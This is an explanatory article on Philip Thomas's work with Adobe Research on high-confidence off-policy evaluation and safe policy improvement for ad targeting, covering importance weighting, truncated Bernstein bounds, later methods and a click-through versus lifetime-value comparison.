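# Philip S. Thomas's work with Adobe on ad recommendation and marketing with off-policy guarantees

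## Why did ad targeting at Adobe call for a guarantee before deployment?

Between 2014 and 2017, the computer scientist Philip S. Thomas worked with Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh of Adobe Research on a problem in online advertising. Companies use software to decide which ad each website visitor sees. When someone proposes a new rule for that decision, the company has to judge, from records of what visitors did under the old rule, whether the new one would bring in fewer clicks. Thomas and his co-authors developed statistical methods that provide a guarantee as well as a forecast. Their field is reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how a program can learn from rewards to make a series of decisions.

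*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents the core of the method. Thomas listed his affiliations on the paper as Adobe Research and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where he was finishing a doctorate under Andrew Barto, while Ghavamzadeh listed Adobe Research and INRIA, the French national institute for computer science. Later that year, the same three extended the method in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* with an algorithm that searches for better rules. Theocharous led a companion paper on recommending ads using a customer's whole history. In 2017 the three published a paper on customers whose behaviour changes over time, and Thomas's web page lists Emma Brunskill and I. Durugkar as further co-authors. Thomas was by then a postdoctoral researcher with Brunskill at Carnegie Mellon University, and he joined the UMass Amherst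 faculty that autumn. His UMass Amherst staff profile also mentions "significant funding from Adobe Research".

The product behind the research was Adobe Target, one of six core components of Adobe Marketing Cloud, a suite of marketing software. According to Thomas and colleagues, about 70% of the money people spent on the web passed through an Adobe product. When a visitor requests a page with space for an ad, Adobe Target represents everything the company knows about that visitor as a list of numbers, called a feature vector, and uses it to choose an ad. *Searching for Safe Policies to Deploy* (2016), a patent application from November 2014, gives age, gender, device, time of day, and the link that brought the visitor to the page as examples of features.

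### One visitor, three visits

Suppose a 34-year-old woman opens a bank's home page on her phone on a Tuesday evening. The bank can show her an ad for a credit card, a mortgage or a savings account. Its *policy* is the rule that turns her features into a probability for each ad. For her, the probabilities might be 0.6 for the card, 0.3 for the mortgage and 0.1 for the savings account. The software picks an ad at random using those probabilities and shows her the card ad, which she ignores. She returns on Saturday with slightly different features, sees the mortgage ad and clicks it. A week later she sees the savings ad and does not click.

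The ordered record of features, ads and clicks is a *trajectory*. If a click earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, her *return* is the sum of the rewards, here 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. In general the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, lets a company value early clicks above late ones. With γ = 0.9, the Saturday click would count for 0.9. Thomas and colleagues set γ to 1 in their advertising experiment, so every click counted equally. They also rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1, which does not change the ranking of policies. A policy's performance is its expected return, the average over the whole population of visitors.

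Now someone at the bank proposes a policy that would give her the mortgage ad on the first visit with probability 0.7. This is the *evaluation policy*, and the policy that produced the records is the *behaviour policy*. The bank knows what she did on Tuesday after seeing the card ad, but not what she would have done after seeing the mortgage ad. Because the behaviour policy involves a random draw, some visitors much like her did see the mortgage ad first. *Off-policy evaluation* uses their trajectories to estimate how the evaluation policy would perform, giving more weight to those that are more likely under the evaluation policy than under the behaviour policy.

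Much ad software treats each visit separately and picks the ad most likely to get a click on that visit, which researchers call a bandit approach. Researchers already had efficient ways to evaluate a bandit policy with a guarantee before deploying it. The Adobe group wanted policies that also considered a visitor's later clicks, because an ad shown on Tuesday can affect what she does on Saturday. According to Thomas and colleagues, the existing methods for evaluating such policies gave estimates without any measure of confidence.

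### What the company stands to lose

If the bank tested the new policy by deploying it and the policy was bad, the bank would lose clicks and sales. Thomas and colleagues start from this worry, that running a worse policy than the current one can be "costly or dangerous". The patent filing *Searching for Safe Policies to Deploy* raises the same concern about companies, which often had to "make a best guess" because they had no measure of how accurate an evaluation was.

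A common compromise is a live test, in which a random share of visitors gets the new policy while the rest keep the old one. This limits the damage a bad policy can do, but the bank has still deployed an untried policy to the real customers in the test group.

Rare clicks also make such tests slow. For their experiment, Thomas and colleagues trained a simulator on data from the website of a Fortune 50 company with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day. In that simulator, choosing between two classes of ads by coin toss led to a click on only about 0.38% of visits, or about 38 clicks in ten thousand visits. A policy 10% worse would bring about 34, but chance alone moves such a count by about six in either direction. A very large site can collect the visits quickly, but a test of what people do over many visits has to wait until they come back, whereas old records already contain the return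 visits.

The company could also test the policy on simulated customers, but the simulator would have to predict how people respond to ads that seldom appear in the records, and how each ad changes what they do next. The simulator that Thomas and colleagues used came from an in-house Adobe tool and described each visitor with 31 numbers. It was good enough for testing a statistical method, because the researchers could check a policy's true performance in the simulation. It would be a weaker basis for a bank's decision, because any error in the simulator would affect the evaluation of the policy. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, later showed how to compute a policy at least as good as a given baseline from an inaccurate model, but their method requires knowing how large the model's errors can be, which is difficult for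 a model of a bank's customers.

Off-policy evaluation needs neither a test group nor a simulator, but its estimates are noisy. Two sets of records from the same website can give quite different estimates for the same policy. Thomas and colleagues concluded that in this application "estimates of performance without associated confidences are not sufficient".

Thomas's 2015 dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, includes an example from digital marketing. The behaviour policy had a click-through rate (clicks divided by visits) of 0.00432. Using 100,000 trajectories, Thomas estimated the evaluation policy's rate at 0.00484, about 12% higher. A manager could not tell from that estimate alone whether the gain was real or due to luck. Thomas also computed a *confidence lower bound*, a number that exceeds the true performance with probability at most 5%. The bound was 0.00447, still about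 3% above the behaviour policy's rate, and a cautious company can act on that. The evaluation policy's true rate was about 0.00496.

Thomas and colleagues call thorough evaluation before execution "imperative" here, which is a strong word. In their second 2015 paper, they note that firms commonly retrain their ad policies every day, presumably without waiting for this kind of guarantee. The change in policy may be larger in the Adobe case. A policy based on whole customer histories can differ greatly from the one in use, and the people who would have to approve it have never seen anything like it run. Thomas and colleagues also write that bounds are necessary "to motivate the potentially risky gamble of executing a new policy", which suggests that the guarantee serves to persuade a marketing department as well as to protect it.

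### A definition of safety

Thomas and colleagues turned the company's worry into a definition. They call an algorithm *safe* if

Pr(the algorithm returns a policy π with ρ(π) < ρ₋) ≤ δ,

where ρ(π) is the performance of the policy π, ρ₋ is a baseline and δ is an error probability. The company chooses both ρ₋ and δ. The bank would normally set ρ₋ to the performance of its current policy, or somewhat higher if switching has a cost of its own. In a guest lecture at Stanford University, Thomas (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, phrased the condition as a promise from the algorithm to its user: with probability at least 1 − δ, it "will not change your policy to one that is worse".

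The guarantee must hold however the user tunes the algorithm's settings, and it may assume only that the world can be described by a partially observable Markov decision process. In this standard mathematical model, the software observes only part of what matters about a visitor, and the rules governing how visitors respond stay fixed over time. Thomas and colleagues use the weaker label *semi-safe* for algorithms that would be safe except that they make a further assumption that is false but reasonable.

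An algorithm may also return no policy at all. The one in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* returns "No Solution Found" when its candidate policy fails the safety test, and the bank then keeps its current policy. An algorithm that always gave this answer would be safe but useless, so a method's usefulness depends on how much data it needs before it can approve a change. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their methods tend to need more data than ordinary reinforcement learning does. Conservative policy iteration, a 2002 algorithm with a theoretical guarantee of steady improvement, needed even more. On a small test problem, it required more trajectories than their plots could show before it changed the policy at all.

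The error probability δ applies to each decision separately. A bank that retrained every day with δ = 0.05 would accept up to about 18 substandard policies a year on average (365 × 0.05). δ also doesn't limit how far below the baseline a bad policy may fall.

Performance is also an average over visitors. In the lecture, Thomas compared two policies. The first gives a reward of a billion with probability one in a million and otherwise nothing, and the second gives 999 or 1,000 with equal probability. The first has an expected reward of about 1,000 and the second 999.5, so switching from the second to the first counts as an improvement under the definition above. Someone who wants protection against that kind of risk has to change the objective. Such extremes hardly arise with clicks, which are worth 1 each.

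Thomas and colleagues repeatedly give medicine as a second motive, listing patient diagnosis, the control of neural prostheses and the automatic dosing of the anaesthetic propofol alongside marketing and news recommendation. In his dissertation, Thomas introduces safety with the example of treating a disease that is sometimes fatal. Doctors already follow a policy when they decide how to treat a patient, and past cases might suggest a better one. He argues that the new policy should be called "safe" only if there is high confidence that it is at least as good as current practice. Brunskill (2018) adapted his slides for *Lecture 12* of her Stanford course, which presents insulin dosing for diabetes alongside the marketing results. The argument for a guarantee is plainly stronger in medicine than in advertising, since a bad dosing policy injures people while it runs. Advertising, however, had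 large amounts of data, and its mistakes cost only money.

### The patent application

Adobe also tried to patent the practice of making deployment depend on a computed risk. Trea's patent listing *Mohammad Ghavamzadeh* includes three Adobe Systems applications published on 26 May 2016 with Thomas as the first-named inventor. The first claim of one, *Risk Quantification for Policy Deployment*, covers a method in which computers receive a new ad policy and apply reinforcement learning and a concentration inequality to records from the policy in use. (A concentration inequality is a theorem that limits how far an average of random quantities is likely to stray from its true value.) The computers then deploy the new policy if there is a guarantee, with high enough confidence, that the policy's performance meets a threshold based at least partly on the current policy's performance.

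This claim makes the definition of safety a condition for deployment, with the threshold as ρ₋ and the confidence level as 1 − δ. None of its steps requires a person's approval. A later claim in *Risk Quantification for Policy Deployment*, for a computer system, does not mention advertising and would cover policies of any kind.

The application seems not to have become a patent. Trea lists twelve granted patents for Ghavamzadeh, and none of the three applications is among them. The patent database Patsnap lists a related application with the same abstract, Adobe's *Searching for Safe Policies to Deploy* (2016), as "inactive", with Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh as inventors.

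## How can old data give a guarantee about an untried policy?

The calculation behind the guarantee starts by reweighting the old records. How much each record counts depends on the two policies' probabilities.

### Weighting the records

The probability of a trajectory is a product of many factors. Some describe the visitor: how likely she is to arrive with certain features, to click on a certain ad, or to come back with different features. The rest are the policy's probabilities of showing each ad. Dividing the trajectory's probability under the evaluation policy by its probability under the behaviour policy cancels everything about the visitor, since she responds to an ad in the same way whichever policy chose it. The ratio that remains is the *importance weight*:

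w = πe(a₁|s₁)/πb(a₁|s₁) × … × πe(a_T|s_T)/πb(a_T|s_T)

Here s₁ stands for the visitor's features at the first visit, a₁ for the ad she saw, T for the number of visits, and πe and πb for the evaluation and behaviour policies. Multiplying the visitor's return by w gives her importance-weighted return, and the average of these returns over all visitors estimates the new policy's performance. The company needs to know the probability with which its software chose each ad, but it doesn't need a model of its customers.

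Suppose the bank has seven offers and has been showing each with probability 1/7. The new policy picks a favourite offer for each visitor, shows it with probability 0.9 and splits the remaining 0.1 equally among the other six. A visit that showed the favourite gets a weight of 0.9 ÷ (1/7) = 6.3, and a visit that showed any other offer gets about 0.117. The weights multiply across visits, so five favourites in a row give 6.3⁵, or about 9,900.

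| Visits out of five that showed the favourite | Share of visitors in the records | Share under the new policy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.3% | 0.001% | 0.00002 |
| 1 | 38.6% | 0.045% | 0.0012 |
| 2 | 12.9% | 0.81% | 0.063 |
| 3 | 2.1% | 7.3% | 3.4 |
| 4 | 0.18% | 32.8% | 184 |
| 5 | 0.006% | 59.0% | 9,924 |

The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that it would be right on average if the bank collected its records many times. For a single visit, if visitors click the favourite with probability p and any other offer with probability q, the expected weighted return is (1/7 × 6.3 × p) + (6/7 × 0.117 × q) = 0.9p + 0.1q, which is the click rate under the new policy.

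An estimate that is right on average can still be far off for a bank with only one set of records. Among 10,000 visitors, there is about a 55% chance that nobody saw the favourite five times running. The estimate then leaves out the experience that 59% of visitors would have under the new policy, and it is probably much too low. If one such visitor does appear in the records and clicked once, that click adds 0.99 clicks per visitor to the estimate, which is absurdly high for web ads. The weighted returns have a long upper tail, with nearly all of them close to zero and a few enormous ones accounting for much of the average.

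A per-step version shortens the tail somewhat. A click on the second visit can't depend on ads the visitor saw later, so its weight needs only the ratios for the first two visits. In the example, a click after two favourites gets a weight of 39.7 regardless of later visits. The whole-trajectory weight would be 9,924 if the next three visits also showed the favourite. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas and colleagues mention this version in a footnote but use whole trajectories for simplicity. In his dissertation, Thomas used a normalized per-step version for the digital-marketing bound of 0.00447 described above.

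If the new policy might show an ad that the old one never showed, the records contain no information about that ad. The weighted average then tends to be too low, because returns can't be negative, so a lower bound computed from it remains valid.

### Cutting off the tail

One standard way to turn an average into a lower bound is Hoeffding's inequality, which subtracts b√(ln(1/δ)/2n) from the average, where n is the number of records and b is the largest value a record could take. For weighted returns, b can be so large that the bound is useless. Thomas and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of mountain car, a standard test problem in which a program must drive an underpowered car out of a valley. In 100,000 trajectories, the average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible value was more than a billion.

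They solved this by choosing a threshold c and replacing every weighted return above c with c. Lowering some of the values cannot raise the true mean, so a lower bound on the mean of the cut values is also a lower bound on the new policy's performance. Taufiq (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, describes limiting the weights as trading variance for bias. Here the bias is downward, so the lower bound remains valid.

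The cut values lie between 0 and c. Thomas and colleagues divide them by c, apply an existing result called the empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the variance observed in the data, and multiply by c again. With probability at least 1 − δ,

ρ(πe) ≥ Ȳ − 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)) − √(2s² ln(2/δ)/n)

where Ȳ is the average of the cut values and s² their sample variance. The term with c in it is a penalty for the range of the data, and the square root is a penalty for their spread. With 95,000 trajectories, δ = 0.05 and c = 100, the range penalty is about 0.009. The general form of the theorem allows a different threshold for each record, and it also covers data from several behaviour policies.

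Raising c discards less of the expected value but increases the range penalty. If every visitor in the seven-offer example clicks once, setting c to 200 removes about 58% of the expected value, nearly all of it from visitors who saw five favourites. Counting one click from such a visitor in full requires a c of about 9,900, which makes the range penalty 0.0085 clicks per visitor even with ten million visitors. If the new policy is very different from the old one, no threshold gives a good bound without a lot of data.

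The threshold c must also not depend on the records used to compute the bound, or the inequality no longer applies. Thomas and colleagues therefore set aside 1/20 of the data, use it to predict which c will give the highest bound, and compute the bound on the other 19/20. They call this split "ad hoc". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the same condition on c and describes the truncated bound as "a safety certificate, not a symmetric standard error".

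On the mountain-car data, the methods gave these lower bounds at 95% confidence:

| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| New inequality | 0.154 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein, without the cut | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

Returns lie between 0 and 1 here, so the two negative bounds are useless. Anderson's inequality gives a better bound because it depends on the largest value observed rather than the largest possible one, but it requires all the records to come from a single behaviour policy. The best threshold for the new inequality was around 100.

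### Two approximate bounds

The new inequality makes no false assumption about the shape of the data, but its bound is cautious as a result. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues offer two alternatives that usually need fewer records but are only semi-safe.

Student's t-test gives a lower bound by subtracting a multiple of the standard error from the average weighted return. It assumes that this average follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). This is nearly true with enough records, but a long tail can make the number needed very large. In the seven-offer example, a typical set of records is missing the largest weights, so the average is too low and the bound is usually conservative, though this isn't guaranteed.

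The other alternative is the bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap, or BCa. The computer draws records at random from the data, with replacement, and averages them. It repeats this 2,000 times, then uses a low percentile of the averages, corrected for bias and skew, as the bound. BCa assumes that redrawing from the sample imitates drawing new visitors from the population. Thomas and colleagues defend it by noting that medical researchers commonly use it.

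They compared error rates on artificial data from a gamma distribution, which has a long upper tail. Over 100,000 trials with a permitted error rate of 5%, the new inequality never produced a bound above the true mean. The t-test's error rate started below 5% and approached it as the samples grew, while BCa's stayed near 5% throughout. In a similar comparison in Thomas's dissertation, with a million trials, BCa's error rate was above 5%.

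Thomas and colleagues call the gamma distribution's tail "similar to that of importance weighted returns", but the resemblance is loose. The distribution they used has a standard deviation of about 0.7 times its mean, compared with about 77 times for the weights in the seven-offer example. The comparison therefore doesn't show how BCa would behave when the new policy is very different from the old one.

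### Two million simulated customers

For the marketing experiment in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas and colleagues used the simulator trained on the Fortune 50 company's data. Each simulated customer visited up to 20 times. The new policy came from an in-house reinforcement learning algorithm. The researchers ran each policy on a million simulated customers. The old policy averaged about 0.0765 clicks per customer and the new one about 0.086, an improvement of 12%.

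The test was whether records from the old policy alone could establish that improvement. With 2 million trajectories, the 95% lower bound was 0.077, just above the old policy's performance. Thomas and colleagues remark that such a small guaranteed gain might not justify the cost of switching. They collected another 3 million trajectories with the old policy, and the bound rose to 0.0803, a guaranteed gain of about 5%. They then ran the new policy for a million trajectories and computed the bound from all 6 million. The caption gives this bound as 0.81, evidently a misprint for 0.081, since 0.81 would be more than nine times the true value. The lower bound from Hoeffding's inequality never rose above −22.

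Given the real site's traffic, 2 million records may sound like a week's work, but real customers might take months to make 20 visits.

Each bound holds with 95% confidence on its own, but the researchers collected more data after seeing the first one. If a company kept collecting data and recomputing the bound until it cleared the company's threshold, each attempt would add another chance of error, and the overall risk could exceed 5%.

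### Searching for a policy without fooling oneself

The same problem is worse when the company has no new policy in mind and wants software to find one. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues explain it with two candidates. If both are substandard and each has a probability δ of passing the test by luck, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 2δ. With a hundred substandard candidates and independent tests at δ = 0.05, that chance would be over 99%. Statisticians call this the multiple-comparisons problem. A search makes it acute because it picks the policy with the best estimated performance from a huge number, and an estimate can be high by luck.

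The algorithm in the paper solves this by splitting the data. It uses 1/5 of the trajectories to choose a single candidate policy. It then uses the remaining 4/5 to compute a lower bound on the candidate's performance, and returns the policy only if the bound reaches the baseline. Because the test data wasn't used to choose the candidate and only one policy is tested, the error probability stays at δ.

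The search can use any method without weakening the guarantee. Thomas and colleagues propose one that uses the training data to predict the lower bound each policy will get on the test data. If any policies are predicted to pass the test, the method chooses the one among them with the highest predicted performance. Otherwise, it chooses the policy with the highest predicted bound.

With few records, such a search tends to find policies that look very good on the training data and then fail. The paper's remedy is to mix the candidate with the original policy. In the seven-offer example, an equal mixture would show the favourite with probability 0.52 instead of 0.9, and the weight for five favourites would drop from about 9,900 to about 650. The algorithm sets the proportions by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data to test a choice made on the rest.

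Thomas and colleagues also built an iterative version called Daedalus, which repeatedly collects trajectories with the best policy approved so far, searches for a new candidate, and tests it. Their experiments used a variant, Daedalus2, that keeps old test data for later rounds. This makes the bounds tighter, but earlier test results influence which policies are proposed later, so the test data are no longer independent of the candidate. The strict guarantee therefore covers Daedalus2 only up to its first change of policy. Thomas and colleagues expected the resulting error to be small compared with the safety margin already built into the inequality.

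They tested Daedalus2 on a marketing simulator built from the data of a different company, which was in the Fortune 20, using the original policy's performance as the baseline and δ = 0.05. Daedalus2 required the fewest trajectories to approve improvements with BCa and the most with the new inequality, but even then it required no more than about 3,000, far fewer than the 2 million in the earlier experiment. One likely reason is that the search selects policies predicted to pass, whereas the earlier experiment had to evaluate whatever policy the in-house algorithm produced.

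No run on the marketing problem approved a policy worse than the baseline. This is limited evidence because each combination of settings had only ten runs. A method that failed in 5% of runs would still have about a 60% chance of no failures in ten. The mountain-car experiment had 100 runs per combination, and its error rate was below 0.6%.

The paper wrongly gave the probability of approving at least one substandard policy over k rounds as at most 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this bound to kδ, capped at 1, and thanked Dohyun P. Kim for noticing the error. With δ = 0.05 and 20 rounds, the correction raises the bound from 10% to 100%, which is no guarantee at all. Thomas adds that the true limit may be lower, perhaps 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ, which would be 64% here, but nobody had proved this for rounds that share training data.

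### Tighter bounds since 2015

A later paper, *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues, 2024), treats the tail more gently by replacing the hard cut with a logarithm. Several of the researchers worked at Criteo, an advertising company. Their method converts a weighted reward x to (1/λ) ln(1 + λx), where λ is a small positive number. With λ = 0.01, a weighted reward of 6.3 becomes 6.1 and one of 1,000 becomes 240, so large values still count, but for less. Averaging the results and subtracting ln(1/δ)/(λn) gives a lower bound. The researchers set λ to 1/√n, so they didn't need to use any data to choose it.

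In one test on 16,384 records, their bound was within 3.5% of the true value. Empirical Bernstein with clipped weights, a close relative of the 2015 method, was 13.8% away. The researchers also ran 110 trials of choosing among four policies, including the one in use. Choosing by the new bound never led to a policy worse than the current one, while choosing by plain estimates sometimes did. Criteo's research summary of the same title gives the motive as deploying only policies "guaranteed to meet some performance thresholds", which is much the same as Adobe's motive.

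Later papers extend the idea. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) deals with records that arrive in successive batches, as they do in Daedalus. The earlier theory did not allow retraining on all past data whenever a new batch came in. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) handles heavy-tailed weighted rewards, assuming that one of their moments, possibly of lower order than the variance, is bounded. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) derives bounds on the whole distribution of rewards. These bounds depend on a quantity computed from the data, typically smaller than the worst-case weight in earlier bounds.

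Other researchers have tried to reduce the drawbacks of splitting the data. In *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025), Sawarni, Jin and colleagues still split the data, but their candidate policy follows the old policy wherever the training data don't show clearly which action is better. They also test up to five candidates, each at an error level of 1% instead of 5%, so that the total stays within 5% (a Bonferroni correction). On synthetic data with at least 1,000 records, the method found improvements more often than two versions of the 2015 algorithm. However, its test relies on a normal approximation, so it would be semi-safe by the Adobe group's definition. *CSPI-MT* (2024) also tests several candidates while calibrating the overall error rate.

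*SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) presents safe noisy policy learning, a method that uses the same records to choose a policy and to test it. The method computes a lower bound for each candidate policy, adds random noise to it, and keeps a handful of candidates whose noisy bounds clear a noisy threshold. The noise ensures that changing any one record hardly affects which candidates are kept, so the choice can't depend too much on chance patterns in a particular data set. The method then recomputes the bounds for the remaining candidates on all the data, at a stricter error level, and returns the best candidate that passes.

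Cho and colleagues tested the method on a technology company's text-message experiment, with 2,949 candidate policies. The aim was to keep more users without raising messaging costs by more than half. With 12,000 records, the method found an acceptable policy in 99.3% of runs, against at most 34% for the alternatives, which included data splitting adapted from the 2015 algorithm. The method did worse than the alternatives when the differences between policies were large compared with the noise. On synthetic data with 2,500 candidates, it succeeded in 20% of runs, compared with 51% for the best data split and 54% for Bonferroni.

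The company had also split its data before the comparison began. Most of the experiment's about 1.2 million records went into constructing the 2,949 candidates, which left only 13,000 for choosing and testing. The new method doesn't split those 13,000 again, but it still needs a list of candidates built from other data.

These newer methods deal with single decisions, where the bank's weight would be 6.3 rather than 9,900. Sakhi and colleagues write that extending their method to sequences would require new concentration bounds. For sequences, Taufiq describes comparing how often each policy brings visitors into a given state instead of multiplying ratios over every visit. This can keep the weights from exploding as visits accumulate, but it normally requires the recorded features to capture everything relevant about a visitor's past, which the 2015 bound does not require.

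## Does optimising for clicks per visitor beat optimising for clicks per visit?

Most ad software optimises for clicks per visit. In *Personalized Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization with Guarantees*, Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh (2015) argued for optimising clicks per visitor instead. They trained a policy of each kind on records from two banks and evaluated both with the lower bounds described above. Each policy did better on the measure it was trained to optimise, so the experiments only partly settle which measure a bank should choose.

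### Clicks, visits and visitors

The paper compares click-through rate (CTR) with life-time value (LTV), which divides the number of clicks by visitors instead of visits.

In the paper's example, visitors under Policy 1 come only once and click half the time, so clicks per visit (CTR) and clicks per visitor (LTV) are both 0.5. Under Policy 2, four visitors make 17 visits and click six times, mostly towards the end. CTR is lower, at 6/17, or 0.35, but LTV is higher, at 6/4, or 1.5. A company that chose by CTR would pick Policy 1 and get a third as many clicks from each visitor.

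LTV is CTR multiplied by the number of visits per visitor (0.353 × 4.25 = 1.5), so the two measures can rank a pair of policies differently only if one policy brings people back more often than the other. Theocharous and colleagues think ads can bring people back, and give BMW's website as an example. A greedy policy shows a visitor a discount on a car straight away, and she either takes it or leaves. A slower policy shows her an attractive finance offer, then a deal on servicing, and then the discount. They expect the slower policy to produce more clicks and more purchases.

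More clicks needn't mean more purchases, though. A customer who clicks all three offers and buys one car adds three clicks, while a customer who clicks the discount and buys the same car adds one. (The group's 2017 study counted orders instead.)

The banks' customers also came back far less often than the visitors in the example. Only about 5% of visits were return visits, so each visitor made about 1.05 visits on average. A policy that doubled return visits without changing CTR would raise LTV by about 5%.

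### Two ways to choose an offer

Both methods use random forests. A random forest makes predictions by averaging many decision trees, each grown on a random part of the data.

The greedy method trains one forest per offer to predict from a visitor's features whether she will click during this visit. The policy shows the offer with the highest prediction with probability 1 − ε and one of the others with probability ε. Theocharous and colleagues set ε to 0.1, as in the seven-offer example above.

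The long-term method is called *fitted Q-iteration*. It starts from the greedy forests and changes what they predict. For each recorded visit, it computes a new target:

y = r + γ × (the highest value predicted for any offer at the next visit)

Here r is the reward for the current visit, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. For the woman who ignored the card ad on Tuesday and came back on Saturday, the greedy target for Tuesday is 0. If the forests give her best offer on Saturday a value of 0.08, the new target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.072, so the card ad gets some credit for her return. If she had never come back, the target would have stayed at 0. Forests trained on these targets estimate reward over two visits, and each further round adds another visit.

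With random forests, the policy's quality goes up and down from round to round, so the last round may not be the best. Theocharous and colleagues therefore computed a lower bound on the policy's performance after each round, using a separate validation set, and kept the policy with the highest bound. They then computed a final bound on a test set they hadn't used for training or selection.

### Four experiments at two banks

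Each bank assigned every new visitor either to random offers or to a targeting policy for the rest of the campaign. Theocharous and colleagues trained on the plentiful records of targeted visitors and divided the visitors who got random offers between the validation and test sets. Random offers suit validation and testing because the probability that the software would show each offer is known and no offer is rare.

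| | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Offers | 7 | 12 |
| Recorded visits | about 200,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Visits with random offers | about 20,000 | 250,000 |
| Weight of one visit that showed the new policy's favourite | 6.3 | 10.8 |

The features included the number of times a visitor had seen each offer, the time since her last visit, her location, her operating system, and demographic details such as age, income and home value. Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh report in a workshop version of the paper, *Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization* (2015), that they saw no improvement over random offers until they discarded most of the features. They kept 20% for the greedy method and fewer for the long-term one, which had few return visits to learn from.

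One experiment computed both measures for the random policy from its own records, where every weight is 1. LTV was higher than CTR, which follows almost directly from their definitions. Another experiment compared the three lower bounds on the second bank's data. BCa was the tightest and the strict inequality was the loosest, the same order as in the Daedalus2 tests.

The main experiment compared the greedy policy, the long-term policy and random offers. The greedy policy had the best bounds for clicks per visit (CTR), and the long-term policy had the best bounds for clicks per visitor (LTV). Theocharous and colleagues plotted this for the first bank and reported the same result for the second. To estimate CTR, they treated each visit as a separate visitor. This estimate keeps the mix of new and returning visitors from the random policy, so it leaves out any effect the new policy would have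 on who comes back.

The last experiment varied ε for the long-term policy at the second bank. Raising ε from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the weight of a favourite from 10.8 to 6, which makes the policy's performance easier to estimate. It also makes the policy worse, because it shows something other than the favourite on half of all visits. Theocharous and colleagues advise using the same ε when comparing two policies. A bank relying on the bound would have to keep that ε after deployment, because the bound applies to the policy including its random choices.

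### How strong is the comparison?

According to the paper's abstract, the long-term method "outperforms the myopic approaches", which is true for LTV but not for CTR. The LTV result also has some weaknesses.

The benchmark was random offers. The plots omit the banks' existing targeting policy, even though its records supplied the training data. A bank deciding whether to switch would want to know whether the new policy beats its current one, and the group's own definition of safety normally requires that comparison too.

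The long-term method's policy was also chosen from several rounds using the validation set, while the greedy method produced only one policy to test. Some of the long-term method's gain may come from that selection rather than from looking ahead. A fairer test would have selected the greedy policy from several versions too.

The comparison is also noisy. Suppose the first bank's test set held 10,000 visitors, about half of whom saw random offers, and people clicked 5% of the time, which fits the plotted values of about 0.04 to 0.06. Even ignoring return visits, the standard error of each policy's estimate would be about 0.005, a tenth of the value, so a 10% improvement could easily be luck. Neither version of the paper gives a figure for the improvement, though the workshop version calls the gains over random offers "incredible". Its conclusion says that the approximate bounds seemed to rank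 the policies clearly and that the strict bound should improve with more data. The ranking therefore seems to depend mainly on methods that are only semi-safe. The second bank's results agree, which helps because that bank had over ten times as many random visits.

A policy's lower bound can be higher because the policy performs better or because its estimate is less noisy, so comparing two lower bounds doesn't test the difference between the policies. Using the same ε reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

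Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, directly estimate the difference between two policies' expected rewards. For each recorded visit, they subtract one policy's probability of showing the ad from the other's, divide by the behaviour policy's probability, and multiply by the reward. A visit where both policies give the ad the same probability contributes zero, so its reward adds no noise. At the first bank, only visits where the two policies were most likely to show different ads would contribute. If those were 30% of visits, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.004, compared with 0.0075 if the two estimates were treated as independent.

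In simulations with 5 to 15 possible actions, the paired estimates detected real differences more often than separate ones. Jeunen and Ustimenko, who worked at the social media company ShareChat, also used their method to train a policy, which they tested live for two weeks on 14.8 million users of a short-video platform. The platform's learned reward rose by 0.14% to 0.32%, but the test detected no change in retention.

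Their method covers single decisions, but the Adobe group could have done something similar in 2015. For each test visitor, they could have subtracted the weighted return under the greedy policy from the weighted return under the long-term policy, then applied the t-test to the differences. The strict inequality would have needed some adaptation, since it relies on values that are never negative.

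"Life-time" also overstates what the group measured. The first bank's data covered one campaign over one month. The LTV would not show whether a customer took out a mortgage a year later or closed her account in irritation.

### From the paper to Adobe Target

Adobe did sell something with a similar name. In an October 2015 post about Adobe Target, Adobe (2015) listed a "customer-lifetime value algorithm" that favoured content likely to produce repeat purchases or sign-ups. Adobe also wrote that most clients see a 20–100% lift, but that figure is for automated personalization in general. In March 2016, Adobe (2016) announced a "new" lifetime value algorithm that took account of all possible future interactions. Adobe recommended it for sites with many returning visitors, which fits the reasoning in the paper. Taft (2016) quoted Adobe's marketing managers on the same feature in *Adobe Target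 Gains New Mobile, Data Science Capabilities*, an article in the trade publication eWEEK.

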